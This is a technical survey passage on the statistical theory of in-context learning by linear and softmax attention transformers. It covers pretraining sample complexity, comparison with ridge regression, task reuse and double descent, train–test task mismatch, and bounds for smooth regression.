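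Their benchmark is the best matrix for prompts of N examples. Up to constants, and for a small enough η, the expected excess risk over it is at most

Σ_j τ²λ_jw_j Π_t (1 − η_tλ_jν_j)² + V·D_eff/T_eff,

where η_t is the step size at step t.

**The bias term** is the error that remains from starting at zero. In direction j, the optimal matrix would reduce the error by τ²λ_jw_j, and each training step removes part of the remaining shortfall. The shortfall decays exponentially, but slowly in directions where the inputs hardly vary.

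**The variance term** comes from learning on a finite sample of tasks. It is proportional to the *effective dimension*,

D_eff = Σ_i Σ_j min{1, (T_eff·η·λ_iν_j)²},

which is a count of the matrix entries that training has had time to move. The feature x_i z_j has variance λ_iν_j. If this is large, gradient descent learns the entry Γ_ij and also picks up a full share of noise, so the entry counts as one. If the variance is tiny, the entry stays near zero and picks up almost no noise.

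Two input spectra show how much this matters. The table assumes about 117,000 tasks, which gives T_eff = 10,000, with N = 20, σ² = τ² = 1, a total input variance of 1, and η = 1/Σ_j ν_j.

| Input dimension (d) | Entries in Γ | D_eff, equal variances | D_eff, each variance half the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 61 |
| 20 | 400 | 400 | 66 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 66 |

#### Does the number of tasks depend on dimension?

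Wu and colleagues say that a "dimension-independent number of linear regression tasks" is enough to pretrain the model. The last column supports this, but the column before it contradicts it. With equal variances (isotropic inputs), every entry counts, and the excess risk is of order d²/T up to logarithms, provided the variance of the outputs stays fixed as d grows. Wu and colleagues also give this worst case. More accurately, the number of tasks needed depends on how many directions the inputs vary in, and extra directions with almost no variance don't increase it.

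Even the worst case improves on Bai and colleagues' bound for linear regression, where the corresponding term was the square root of d²/T.

A bound that doesn't depend on d can still shrink slowly as tasks are added. If the variances fall as λ_i = i^(−a) with a > 1, the leading term is T_eff^(1/a − 1), so for a = 2, halving the error bound takes four times as many tasks. If each variance is half the one before, the bound is (N² + log²T_eff)/T_eff, which shrinks much faster. Both rates require T_eff to be much larger than N³. The N² appears because training starts at zero, and the optimal matrix is further from zero for longer sequences. In directions where the inputs vary little, γ_j is roughly proportional to N.

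#### Twenty equal directions

Suppose the inputs vary equally in s directions and not at all in the others, with a total variance of 1, and that N is at most s. The sum of the ν_j is then of order 1/N, so η is of order N and the product ηλ_iν_j is 1/s². After T_eff steps each of the s² relevant entries has had T_eff/s² units of training, and the bound has two regimes:

- N/s + T_eff/s² while T_eff is at most s²;
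- s²/T_eff after that.

The bound gives no useful guarantee until T_eff passes s², because before then the bias has hardly fallen and noise is already building up in all s² entries. For s = 20, this takes about 3,200 tasks. Bringing s²/T_eff down to 0.01 takes about 530,000 tasks for s = 20 (T/log T has to reach 40,000, using natural logarithms) and about 2.35 million for s = 40. The number of tasks needed does not depend on the ambient dimension d, so 20 active directions out of 1,000 need no more tasks than 20 out of 20.

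These figures leave out constants, and the constant in the proof is over a million. The number of tasks needed is probably far lower than the number the proof guarantees is enough. The rule that gave 36/T for the line through the rooms suggests that an exact least-squares fit with 400 parameters and a residual variance of 1.67 would reach 0.01 with roughly 70,000 tasks.

With equal variances, the optimal matrix is a multiple of the identity, so a trainer who knew this could fit a single number. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025) show in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* that gradient descent on the exact expected loss, started from zero with very small steps, keeps the matrix a multiple of the identity throughout. The factor of s² therefore comes from sampling noise, mostly in the off-diagonal entries, which should be zero.

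The worst case also assumes a single query per task. Bordelon and colleagues find that if each training context has a number of queries proportional to d, a number of contexts proportional to d is enough. One query with its answer provides one equation for the entries of Γ. A set of d queries on the same prompt provides d equations, which determine the vector Γz for that prompt, and d different prompts can determine the whole matrix. The d² is therefore a count of scored predictions, and a trainer can get many of them from each task.

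#### Where the two terms come from

The proof subtracts the optimal matrix Γ* from both sides of the training update. The error in the matrix then follows

Γ_t − Γ* = (Γ_{t−1} − Γ*) − η_t xxᵀ(Γ_{t−1} − Γ*)zzᵀ − η_tΞ_t,

where Ξ_t is a random matrix with mean zero. This recursion is linear, so the final error is the sum of two parts. One is the initial error after every step has acted on it, which gives the bias term. The other is the noise from each step after all later steps have acted on it, which gives the variance term. The expected square of a sum is at most twice the sum of the expected squares, so the proof can bound the parts separately.

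The difficulty is that the noise in different entries is correlated, and keeping track of every pair of entries takes d⁴ numbers. But along the principal directions, the excess risk depends only on the expected squared error of each entry, which leaves d² numbers. If the steps are small enough that the entries do not amplify one another's noise, the variance part u_ij of the squared error in entry Γ_ij obeys, roughly,

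new u_ij = (1 − η_tλ_iν_j)² × old u_ij + cη_t²Vλ_iν_j,

with c a constant. Noise builds up while the step size is large, and the later, smaller steps average most of it away. An entry that has had time to learn ends up adding about V/T_eff to the risk. An entry with little training adds V/T_eff times (T_eff·ηλ_iν_j)², and adding up all the entries gives V·D_eff/T_eff.

### Comparison with ridge regression

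A small excess over the best matrix would be of little use if the best matrix predicted badly. The natural standard is the Bayes predictor, which for these tasks is ridge regression. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the inputs in the prompt, and let **y** be the vector of outputs. The posterior density of the coefficients is proportional to

exp[−‖**y** − Xβ‖²/(2σ²) − ‖β‖²/(2τ²)].

The exponent is quadratic, so the posterior is normal and its mean is also its peak. Finding the peak means minimising ‖**y** − Xβ‖² + (σ²/τ²)‖β‖², as ridge regression does, and the solution is

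(XᵀX + (σ²/τ²)I)⁻¹Xᵀ**y**.

With a single input that always equals 1, this is the sum of the outputs divided by n + σ²/τ². That is the same shrinkage rule as in the building example when the population mean is zero.

Ridge regression uses the prompt's own inputs, through XᵀX, so it corrects for inputs that happen to be spread unevenly. The attention layer applies the same Γ to every prompt, and Γ reflects only the average covariance of the inputs, so an uneven spread acts as extra noise. The formula for γ_j therefore contains V, the whole variance of an output, where the ridge penalty contains only σ².

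Wu and colleagues prove that this costs little when n is close to N and the signal is not much stronger than the noise. With μ = σ²/(τ²n), both methods have an error above the noise level of order

τ² Σ_i min{μ, λ_i}.

Each direction with variance above μ adds about σ²/n to the error, the usual amount for estimating one coefficient. A direction with less variance is not worth estimating, so it adds its whole signal, τ²λ_i.

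They describe the pretrained model as Bayes optimal in this case, but their result only compares orders of magnitude. For long prompts in the equal-variance case, the exact formulas show that the attention layer's error is about V/σ² times that of ridge regression, or twice as large when signal and noise have equal variance. Without noise, the errors no longer have the same order of magnitude. Given 40 noiseless examples in 20 directions of equal variance, least squares recovers the task exactly, but the best single attention layer still has an error of 34 per cent of the signal's variance.

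#### When the test prompt has a different length

The matrix is optimal only for prompts of the length used in training. The next table gives the error above the noise level for 20 equal directions with τ² = σ² = 1, where always predicting zero would give an error of 1. The attention figures are exact for fully trained models, and the ridge regression figures are large-dimension approximations.

| Test examples (n) | Ridge regression | Attention, N = n | Attention, N = 20 | Attention, N = 200 |
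|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.33 | 5.68 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.44 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

Training on long prompts and testing on short ones is worse than the reverse. With N = 200, the multiplier is 16.6, which suits an accurate z. Five examples give a very inaccurate z, and the multiplier amplifies its errors so much that the prediction is far worse than no prediction at all. The model trained with N = 20 shrinks too much on longer prompts, so its error levels off at 0.45 however many examples are added. Mixing prompt lengths in training would only produce a compromise, since no single matrix suits all lengths.

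For variances that fall as i^(−a), and n smaller than N by at least a constant factor, Wu and colleagues derive these rates:

- ridge regression: n^(1/a − 1);
- attention: N^(1/a)/n.

The attention layer's error is larger by a factor of (N/n)^(1/a). With a = 2, N = 400 and n = 25, its rate is 0.8 instead of 0.2. The gap comes from directions with variances between about 1/N and 1/n. These are worth estimating from N examples but not from n. The attention layer estimates them from n, and each adds about 1/n to its error. When each variance is half the one before, few directions fall in that range, and the rate rises only from (log n)/n to (log N)/n.

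### The simulations

Wu and colleagues trained the model with d = 100 and N = n = 200 on 10 to 100,000 tasks. They used two spectra, one in which the variance halves from each direction to the next and one in which it falls as 1/i². With both, the error fell toward that of ridge regression as the number of tasks grew. With 100,000 tasks, changing the dimension from 10 to 100 made little difference. In runs with d = 20 and N = 40, the model performed close to ridge regression for n near 40 but worse than it on much shorter prompts.

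These results agree with the theory, but they don't test the claim about dimension because neither spectrum has equal variances. They also fall outside the range where the two rates for decaying spectra apply. With N = 200, N³ is 8 million, while 100,000 tasks give a T_eff of only about 8,700. The model evidently learns at a T_eff far below that range.

A three-layer transformer with two heads also approached ridge regression as the number of tasks grew. Its inputs had 20 dimensions, and the variance of the i-th was proportional to i^(−4), which left only a few directions to learn. Each task supplied 64 sequences, so the number of sequences (T) rose with the number of tasks (K), and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

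Other runs of the one-layer model changed how the outputs depend on the inputs. Replacing normal noise with uniform noise made almost no difference. Passing βᵀx through a sigmoid increased the error significantly, and squaring βᵀx increased it further. The model can't learn the square because, for a given task, (βᵀx)² is uncorrelated with every coordinate of x, so z averages to zero and carries almost no usable information about β. *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* (2026) shows that linear attention can learn only the linear component of a nonlinear function of βᵀx, and the rest of the network has to supply anything more.

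### What the linear parameterisation leaves out

An ordinary attention layer has separate query, key and value matrices, and Γ is a product of them. The loss is convex in Γ, so there is a single minimum for gradient descent to find. The loss is not convex in the separate matrices, and Wu and colleagues leave training those matrices directly to future work.

Other research stays closer to the original parameters, mainly by assuming unlimited tasks. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) reviews a proof that linear attention converges to the best solution when trained on the expected loss, and a comparison in which merged and separate key and query weights followed markedly different paths during training. *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* (2025) tracks two weight matrices at once. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025)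 restores the softmax and compares its training with that of linear attention on infinitely long prompts, which reaches the Bayes risk. Training on the expected loss amounts to having unlimited tasks, so such results show what training converges to but not how many tasks it needs.

The single layer also depends on the inputs keeping the same covariance between pretraining and testing, and Bordelon and colleagues calculate the error when the covariance changes. In a long prompt, a one-layer model divides by the variance each input had in pretraining. If every variance doubles, its estimated coefficients are twice too large, and its error equals that of always predicting zero. If the variances triple, the error is four times that. Ridge regression would not be affected, because it uses the covariance of the inputs in the prompt. Bordelon and colleagues also find that when the covariance varies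 from context to context during pretraining, extra layers improve predictions even with unlimited examples, because each layer can take another gradient step.

#### More than one pass

One-pass training uses each sequence once, which is wasteful if tasks are scarce. Pretraining Γ is a linear regression, so results on repeated passes in ordinary regression give some idea of what to expect from reusing sequences. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) studies inputs whose variances fall as i^(−a) and whose contributions to the output fall as i^(−b). If a > b > 1, repeated data are as good as fresh data for up to about T^(a/b − 1) passes over T data points. With a = 3, b = 2 and T = 10,000, that is 100 passes, and for a large enough model the error rate improves from T^(−1/3), about 0.046, to T^(−1/2), or 0.01. The theorem does not directly cover in-context learning,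 where the features are products of a query and a prompt average.

Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, analyse linear attention trained by repeated gradient steps on a fixed set of T prompts, each from a different noiseless task with isotropic inputs. The loss is quadratic, so they can solve for the weights at every moment of training. With d = 10, N = 100 and a small penalty on large weights, the model memorised when trained on ten prompts, and its training error fell almost to zero while its error on new tasks rose. With 100 prompts, the error on new tasks fell throughout training.

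Bai and Huang also find a threshold at d² prompts in a version without the penalty. With fewer prompts, some combinations of the weights are undetermined. At exactly d², the data determine one combination so weakly that the gap between test and training error peaks sharply, and the model generalises only with more prompts than that. The bound for one-pass training has no such peak. A single pass with shrinking steps barely moves the weakly determined combinations from zero, so it does not fit the training prompts closely enough to memorise them.

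## Exact error curves when tasks are reused

Reusing tasks, with new inputs and new noise each time, increases the number of sequences, T, but not the number of distinct tasks, K. The extra sequences give more data for fitting the model's weights but no new information about the population of tasks. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, therefore vary T and K separately. They use almost the same one-layer model as Wu and colleagues but calculate its error in high dimensions instead of bounding it.

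Pretraining uses K task vectors, drawn once with independent standard normal coefficients. Each of the T sequences uses one of these vectors, picked at random, with N fresh examples and a query. The inputs vary equally in all d directions and are scaled so that the noiseless outputs have variance 1. The noise has variance r, so a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1 + r. Test prompts are as long as pretraining prompts (n = N).

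As before, the model combines the query, a learned matrix Γ and the prompt's average of inputs times outputs. It also has d further weights, which drop out of the error formulas when d is large. Lu and colleagues fit Γ to all T sequences at once by ridge regression, with a penalty λ on large weights, instead of making one pass of stochastic gradient descent. Most of their results are for the limit as λ goes to zero.

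Reusing tasks makes it necessary to distinguish two test errors:

- The *new-task error* is the expected squared error when the test task is a fresh draw from the normal distribution. This is the ICL risk, measured against noisy outputs.
- The *training-task error* is the same quantity when the test task is one of the K training vectors, with new inputs and new noise.

The difference between the two errors, which Lu and colleagues call g_task, measures how much the model depends on having seen the task before. It is zero for ridge regression fitted to the prompt alone, because that method has no access to the training tasks. A small difference doesn't mean the model is accurate, since both errors can be large.

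### Three scalings

Lu and colleagues let d grow while holding three ratios fixed:

c = N/d, k = K/d and t = T/d².

Each ratio compares an amount of data with the number of unknowns it has to determine.

A task vector has d coefficients, and each example in the prompt gives one noisy equation for them. A prompt therefore needs on the order of d examples.

The model also has to learn how tasks vary. K task vectors span at most K directions, so if K is below d, no training task has any component in the remaining directions. Even with K = 2d, the variance of the training tasks ranges from about 0.09 to 2.9 across their principal directions, although the true variance is 1 in every direction. With K = 10d, the range narrows to between 0.47 and 1.73.

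Finally, Γ has d² entries, and each sequence supplies one scored answer, so T has to be of order d². (With many queries per sequence, as in the analysis of Bordelon and colleagues, it would be lower.)

For d = 100, the three scalings give hundreds of examples per prompt, hundreds of tasks and tens of thousands of sequences. With t = k = 2, there are 20,000 sequences and 200 tasks, so each task appears in about 100 sequences.

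### The error for long prompts

The formula is simplest when prompts are very long and the penalty is negligible. For t > 1 and k > 1, the new-task error is

r + rk / [(k − 1)(t − 1)].

Ordinary least squares explains both factors. In a very long prompt, the scaled average of inputs times outputs equals the task vector w, so the model predicts xᵀΓw. The correct answer is xᵀw plus noise. Pretraining is then a regression on the d² products x_i w_j, and the correct Γ is the identity matrix. Fitting p coefficients to T observations by least squares adds about rp/(T − p) to the error on data like the training data. With p = d² and t = T/d², the added error is r/(t − 1), so the total error on training tasks is r + r/(t − 1).

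New tasks are not quite like the training data. Where the training tasks happen to vary little, the fit determines the corresponding entries of Γ poorly, with an error variance inversely proportional to the tasks' variance in that direction. A new task has a variance of 1 in every direction, including these. The added error therefore grows by the average of 1/(training variance) over the principal directions. For K random vectors in d dimensions, that average is close to K/(K − d), or k/(k − 1). (This argument treats the products x_i w_j as if they were normally distributed, but the general formula of Lu and colleagues has the same limit.)

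With r = 0.1, the new-task error is:

| Distinct tasks | T = 2d² | T = 10d² |
|---|---|---|
| K = 1.1d | 1.20 | 0.222 |
| K = 2d | 0.300 | 0.122 |
| K = 10d | 0.211 | 0.112 |
| A fresh task every time | 0.200 | 0.111 |

Reusing tasks raises the error only slightly once K is several times d. When d = 100, using 1,000 tasks about 100 times each gives an error of 0.112, compared with 0.111 for 100,000 different tasks. But with K = 1.1d and T = 2d², the error is higher than if the model always predicted zero. More sequences from the same tasks can compensate for this, because the two factors multiply each other.

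Reusing tasks does less harm in the long-prompt limit. When the prompt is shorter, the model also has to shrink its estimates, and it learns how much to shrink them in each direction from the K training tasks. Even with unlimited sequences, for prompts of N = d examples and r = 0.1, the full formula gives a new-task error of 0.70 for K = 2d and 0.62 for fresh tasks.

### The peak at T = d²

The factor 1/(t − 1) grows without limit as T falls towards d². Below d² there are fewer equations than entries in Γ, so many matrices fit the training answers perfectly, noise included. A vanishing penalty selects the smallest of them. For long prompts and fresh tasks, the error is then

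1 − t + r/(1 − t) for t < 1, and rt/(t − 1) for t > 1.

The term 1 − t is the part of the signal that the sequences leave undetermined, and the terms with r come from fitting the noise. With r = 0.1, the error falls to 0.63 at t = 0.68 and then rises without limit as t approaches 1. It returns to 0.63 only at t = 1.19, so increasing the number of sequences by 75 per cent, from 0.68d² to 1.19d², does not reduce the error.

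This pattern of falling, rising and falling again is called *double descent*. At the peak, the fit gives huge values to combinations of entries that the data barely determine, as it does at the peak Bai and Huang found for noiseless tasks.

A penalty λ prevents the huge errors near T = d². Solving the equations of Lu and colleagues for long prompts, fresh tasks, r = 0.1 and T = d² gives an error of 1.65 with λ = 0.001 and 0.37 with λ = 0.1, the best penalty there. At T = 2d², the best penalty reduces the error only from 0.20 to 0.18, so the penalty matters mostly near the peak.

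Lu and colleagues doubt that the peak would appear in a model trained on a stream of fresh data, which is close to how most large language models are trained.

### The transition at K = d

To see what happens with few tasks, suppose there are unlimited sequences. The fitted matrix then tends to

Γ = R(R + sI)⁻¹, with s = (1 + r)d/N,

where R is the covariance matrix of the K training vectors (their average outer product), and s is the variance of the sampling error in the prompt's scaled average. In a direction where the training tasks have variance v, the model multiplies the prompt's estimate by v/(v + s). This is the same shrinkage rule as in the building example, with the variance between rooms estimated from K rooms.

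If K is below d, then v is zero in d − K directions, and the model gives those components of every prompt a weight of zero. That does no harm on training tasks, which have no components there. But a new task has, on average, a share 1 − K/d of its signal in those directions, and the model misses all of it. For long prompts and large t, the difference between the two errors tends to

g_task = (1 − k)[1 + (r/(1 + r)) × Nd/T] for k < 1, and 0 for k > 1.

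(Lu and colleagues print the ratio Nd/T inverted in this limit, but their full formula gives the version above.) The slope changes abruptly at K = d, which they describe as a phase transition between memorising the training tasks and solving new ones. With prompts of ordinary length, the curve has no sharp corner, and the difference shrinks roughly as 1/k for large k.

Below the transition, the linear model learns the subspace that the K vectors span, so it can still solve a new task that lies in that subspace. "Memorising" is a loose description of this, because the model cannot store a list of tasks.

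Lu and colleagues compare linear attention with a true memoriser, the Bayes predictor under the assumption that the task is one of the K training vectors. Given a long prompt, this predictor picks the training vector closest to the true one. It is the best possible method on training tasks, but it does badly on new tasks until K is exponentially large in d, because random vectors in high dimensions are rarely close together. For d = 100 and K = 200, the nearest training vector gives an error of about 1.45 above the noise level, which is worse than predicting zero. Reducing that to 0.5 would take more than 10¹⁸ training tasks. Linear attention with the same 200 tasks, long prompts, r = 0.1 and T = 4d² has an error of only 0.07 above the noise level.

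### When longer prompts raise the error

The next table applies the full formula to T = 4d² and r = 0.1, with no penalty. Each cell has the new-task error first and the training-task error second.

| Distinct tasks | N = d | N = 10d | N = 100d |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = d/2 | 1.10 / 0.55 | 0.93 / 0.20 | 2.24 / 0.14 |
| K = 2d | 0.91 / 0.75 | 0.32 / 0.26 | 0.18 / 0.15 |
| A fresh task every time | 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.15 / 0.15 |

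With fresh tasks, longer prompts always reduce the error. With K = d/2, the error on training tasks also falls steadily as prompts get longer, but the error on new tasks falls at first and then more than doubles.

The cause lies in the directions that no training task uses. In those directions, the prompt's average contains only sampling error, which shrinks as prompts get longer. A regression feature with a tiny variance has a very uncertain coefficient, so with finitely many sequences, the corresponding entries of Γ are random rather than exactly zero, and they get larger as N grows. These large entries do no damage in pretraining because they multiply tiny features, but a new task has real signal in those directions, and the entries amplify it. The factor Nd/T in the formula for g_task reflects this effect, which more sequences reduce.

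Without a penalty, the new-task error grows without limit as prompts lengthen whenever k ≤ min(t, 1). When K is slightly above d, the error can fall and then rise as prompts lengthen. For K = 1.1d, T = 4d² and r = 0.1, it is 0.46 at N = 10d, 0.37 at N = 30d, and 0.47 for infinitely long prompts.

The error grows without limit partly because Lu and colleagues let the penalty vanish first and then let the prompt length grow. In the opposite order, the sampling error disappears before it can affect the fit, and the error for K = d/2 in the table's setting would level off at 0.61. Their simulations with a very small penalty follow the growing curve. They note that making the penalty depend suitably on the prompt length would prevent this growth, so a trainer who tuned the penalty would probably not see it.

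### Tests on nonlinear transformers

Lu and colleagues trained four fuller architectures on the same kind of data:

- linear attention with separate query, key and value matrices;
- softmax attention alone;
- two blocks of softmax attention, each followed by a small feedforward network;
- three such blocks.

In the tests of T, every sequence had a fresh task, N equalled d, and the noise variance was 0.01. The model trained on the same fixed set of sequences repeatedly, typically about 10,000 times.

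Lu and colleagues plot full error curves for three architectures. For each, the error as a function of T/d² was roughly the same for d = 20, 40 and 80, and it had a peak. They also estimated how the peak's position depends on d, using the number of sequences at which the model could no longer fit its training data. The theory predicts a position proportional to d². The fitted exponents were 1.87 for full linear attention, 1.66 for softmax attention alone, 2.13 for two blocks and 2.08 for three blocks. Lu and colleagues treat all four as approximately 2. That is fair for three of them, but with an exponent of 1.66, quadrupling d multiplies the number of sequences at the peak by 10 instead of 16.

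They tested how K affects the two-block transformer, with T = 10d². The difference between new-task and training-task error again depended mainly on K/d, and it approached zero while K was still below d. The transformer therefore needed fewer tasks than the linear theory predicts, perhaps because it isn't restricted to a single matrix. Larger transformers also show a threshold in the number of tasks, which a later section covers.

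### Which steps are heuristic

Lu and colleagues prove some parts of the derivation and argue for others. They prove the formula for the test error of any given Γ, and the identities that express the error of the fitted Γ in terms of the inverse of a random matrix. This matrix has about d² rows and is essentially the sample covariance of the T sequences' features plus the penalty.

The heuristic part replaces this random inverse with a deterministic one. It removes one sequence at a time and replaces the terms involving that sequence with their averages given its task. It then ignores terms of order 1/N, puts the sequence back, and replaces quantities specific to one task with their average over all K tasks. These approximations leave five remainders. Lu and colleagues state what must be shown for them to vanish in high dimensions, but don't prove it. The derivation also gives the task vectors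 a fixed length, whereas the simulations use normally distributed ones.

The formulas are therefore predictions rather than theorems. The evidence for them is good, since simulations with d = 100 closely match the curves for both test errors. For long prompts and fresh tasks, the formulas also reduce to known results for ordinary regression in d² dimensions.

### When training and test tasks vary in different directions

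The new tasks so far came from the same distribution as the training tasks. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrain–Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, extend the calculation to training tasks with any covariance matrix C_train and test tasks with any other, C_test. The inputs still vary equally in all directions. For t > 1 and no penalty, the new-task error has the form

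B + (1/d) × trace(C_test A), with A = s²(R + sI)⁻² + p(R + sI)⁻¹.

R is again the covariance of the K training vectors, and s is (r + average variance in C_train) × d/N. The final formula replaces the random inverses with an average that depends only on C_train and k. p is the error on training tasks that would remain with unlimited sequences, divided by t − 1. B depends on the test tasks only through their total variance.

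The first part of A is the signal the model loses through shrinkage, because I − Γ equals s(R + sI)⁻¹. The second part is the effect of random errors in Γ. Both are largest in directions where the training tasks varied least. The trace term therefore measures misalignment, and it is high when test tasks vary mostly in directions where the training tasks varied little.

Suppose the training tasks have variance 1.9 in half the directions and 0.1 in the other half, with s = 0.1 and unlimited tasks and sequences. The model multiplies its estimates by 0.95 in the first group of directions and by 0.5 in the second. For test tasks with the same total variance, the error above the noise level is 0.060 if they lie entirely in the first group, 0.073 if they follow the training distribution, and 0.308 if they lie entirely in the second group. Error can therefore be lower on test tasks that differ from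 the training distribution than on tasks drawn from it. Letey and colleagues prove, given their formula and t > 1, that for a fixed total variance the error is lowest when all test tasks lie along the strongest training direction.

#### When more tasks do harm

In one of their examples, the variance of the training tasks declines evenly from the first direction to the last, with N = 2d, T = 4d² and r = 0.01. The formula gives these new-task errors at the two extremes of task diversity:

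| Test tasks | K far below d | Unlimited K |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest training direction only | 1.02 | 0.33 |
| Same distribution as in training | 1.02 | 0.41 |
| Weakest training direction only | 1.02 | 1.46 |

With very few tasks, Γ is almost zero and so is every prediction. As K grows, the model uses more directions of the prompt, and each adds some sampling error. The remaining training error also rises, which makes the entries of Γ noisier. For most test tasks, the recovered signal reduces error far more than these effects increase it. But a test task in the weakest direction has almost no recoverable signal, because the trained model gives that direction almost no weight, and the added noise still increases its error. More tasks from an unsuitable distribution can therefore leave the model with higher error than no pretraining, although more tasks from a suitable one would help.

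Test error can also be lower when the training distribution differs from the test distribution. Letey and colleagues fix a test distribution whose variance along the i-th direction falls as i^(−0.9), and vary how steeply the training variances fall. When K is small, making the training variances fall more steeply than the test variances gives a lower test error than matching them. A few tasks can't cover every direction well, so it is better to learn the important ones accurately. The advantage fades as K grows, and too steep a decline raises the error because the training tasks no longer cover enough directions.

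#### Does the measure work for transformers?

Letey and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer with softmax attention, with d = 20, N = 40 and T = 1,600. They then tested it on many task distributions and ranked these by the transformer's error and by four measures of mismatch. The rank correlations were:

| Measure of mismatch | Rank correlation with error |
|---|---|
| Trace term from the theory | 0.99 |
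| Simpler version, using only (R + sI)⁻¹ | 0.98 |
| trace(C_test C_train⁻¹) | 0.96 |
| Inverse of centred kernel alignment, a general similarity score | 0.39 |

The formula predicts the ranking very well for an architecture it wasn't derived for. But the third measure ignores N, K and T and does almost as well, so this experiment gives little support for the formula's finer details. Penalising test variance in directions that were weak in pretraining seems to be what matters. The similarity score does not do this. It treats the two distributions symmetrically, so it counts test tasks concentrated in the strongest training direction as dissimilar even though they are easy. All the test distributions had the same principal directions as the training tasks, and rotated distributions might separate the first three measures more clearly.

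### Depth, width, context and training time

All these curves are for a single attention layer, whose error stays above a minimum however much data it is trained on. Bordelon and colleagues calculate how much of this minimum comes from the lack of depth. When the inputs vary equally in all directions and there is no noise, the best single layer has an error of 1/(1 + N/d), or 0.5 for N = d. With unlimited layers, the error is 1 − N/d when N is below d and zero otherwise. Here depth matters only when prompts are short, because the single-layer error also approaches zero as N grows.

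Depth has a larger role when the covariance of the inputs rotates randomly from one sequence to the next. Suppose that, within each sequence, the variances of the inputs fall as i^(−a) and the signal beyond the first i directions falls as i^(−ab). Bordelon and colleagues find that the error behaves approximately like a sum of four terms, proportional to

(training steps)^(−b/(2+b)), (width)^(−ab), (depth)^(−b) and (prompt length)^(−ab).

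With a = 2 and b = 1, halving each term takes eight times as many steps, 1.4 times the width, twice the depth and 1.4 times the prompt length. If only one of these four resources grows, the error levels off at the sum of the other three terms, so adding pretraining data to a shallow model eventually stops helping. For a fixed amount of computation, the best depth is proportional to (width)^a. Bordelon and colleagues derive each exponent with the other three resources unlimited, so the sum is an approximation.

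The exponent for training steps depends on how the attention layer is parameterised as well as on the tasks, so a measured rate of improvement reflects both. When gradient descent adjusts the query, key and value matrices separately, starting from small values, the exponent changes from b/(2 + b) to 5b/(5b + 2). For b = 1, it rises from 1/3 to 5/7, so halving the term takes 2.6 times as many steps rather than eight times as many.

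This law has no term for K, because every training step uses fresh sequences with fresh tasks. Bordelon and colleagues leave the effect of repeating tasks in deep models to future work.

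## Bounds for smooth regression functions

The exact curves for linear attention rely on the tasks being linear. When a task can be any smooth function, theorists generally prove upper bounds instead, and most of the proofs follow the same recipe:

1. Choose a statistical procedure that predicts well from n examples.
2. Show that some transformer in a given class imitates it.
3. Bound how much worse the empirical risk minimiser can be than the imitator. This depends on the size of the class and on the number of pretraining sequences, T.

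A larger class makes imitation easier, but searching it requires more sequences. Unless stated otherwise, each sequence has a new task, pretraining sequences are as long as the test prompt (N = n), and the benchmark is the noise level.

### The best possible rate from n examples

For a up to 1, a function has smoothness a if moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most a constant times r^a. For larger a, the function has derivatives up to order k, the largest whole number below a, and its derivatives of order k satisfy the same condition with exponent a − k. Functions with a bounded slope have a = 1, and functions whose slope changes at a bounded rate have a = 2.

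A simple way to predict at a query is to average the outputs of all examples within a distance h. The function values there can differ from the value at the query by about h^a, which adds h^(2a) to the squared error. About nh^d examples lie within range, so the noise adds about 1/(nh^d). The two are equal when h = n^(−1/(2a+d)), and both are then

n^(−2a/(2a+d)).

No method has a faster worst-case rate. A bump of width h can be about h^a high, and it can be detected reliably from the nh^d examples that fall on it only if nh^d × h^(2a) is well above 1. At the width just derived, this product is about 1. Such bumps cause the minimum error that remains however much pretraining is done.

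Suppose a = 1, d = 2 and n = 10,000. Then h is 0.1, about 100 examples lie near the query, and the rate is 0.01. With d = 10 and the same a and n, the rate rises to 0.22.

### Counting models with covering numbers

Suppose we choose the model with the lowest training loss on T sequences from a class of S models. A poor model can have a low training loss by luck. If its risk exceeds the best model's by ε, the chance that its training loss is lower than the best model's is roughly e^(−cTε²) for some constant c. With S models, this is likely to happen for at least one of them unless Tε² exceeds log S. The chosen model's excess risk over the best model is therefore of order √(log S/T).

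A class of transformers is infinite, but many of its members are nearly identical. A *δ-cover* is a finite set of models such that every model in the class makes predictions within δ of some model in the set, on every prompt. The size of the smallest such set is the *covering number*, and its logarithm replaces log S. Rounding every weight to a fixed number of digits can produce a cover, so the logarithm is roughly the number of weights times the number of digits each one needs.

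The pretraining theorem of Bai and colleagues is an early general result of this kind. For L layers, each with H heads, width D and D′ hidden units, the estimation term is of order

√(L²(HD² + DD′)/T),

up to logarithms. A layer has about HD² + DD′ weights, which accounts for one factor of L. The other reflects the extra digits that deeper networks need, because rounding errors can grow from layer to layer.

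The theorem applies to any bounded regression problem for which someone can construct an imitating transformer, but the size of the construction matters. For logistic regression, Bai and colleagues use about d³N heads, and the excess risk over the true class probabilities for each task is of order √(d⁵N/T) + d/N. Longer sequences therefore make the pretraining term larger. With d = 5 and N = 1,000, d/N is 0.005, and bringing the pretraining term down to the same level takes about 125 billion sequences, leaving out constants and logarithms. For linear regression, the pretraining term falls below the prompt term once T is of order κ²N²/σ⁴. (They print κ²N/σ², which does not follow from their bound.)

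The square root in the estimation term can be avoided when the loss is squared error and the benchmark is the noise level. A model with a small excess risk makes nearly the same predictions as the true function, so their losses differ little on most sequences and chance affects the comparison less. The probability of a misleading result is then about e^(−cTε), and the estimation term improves to (log S)/T. In exchange, the bounds include twice the imitator's excess risk, which doesn't change its rate.

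### A transformer that runs local regression

Ching, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers*, apply the recipe with a very small class of transformers. They prove that, for any a > 0, the empirical risk minimiser reaches the rate n^(−2a/(2a+d)) with T of order n^(2a/(2a+d)) log³ n. They assume that the inputs lie in a unit cube with a density bounded above and away from zero, and that the functions and noise are bounded.

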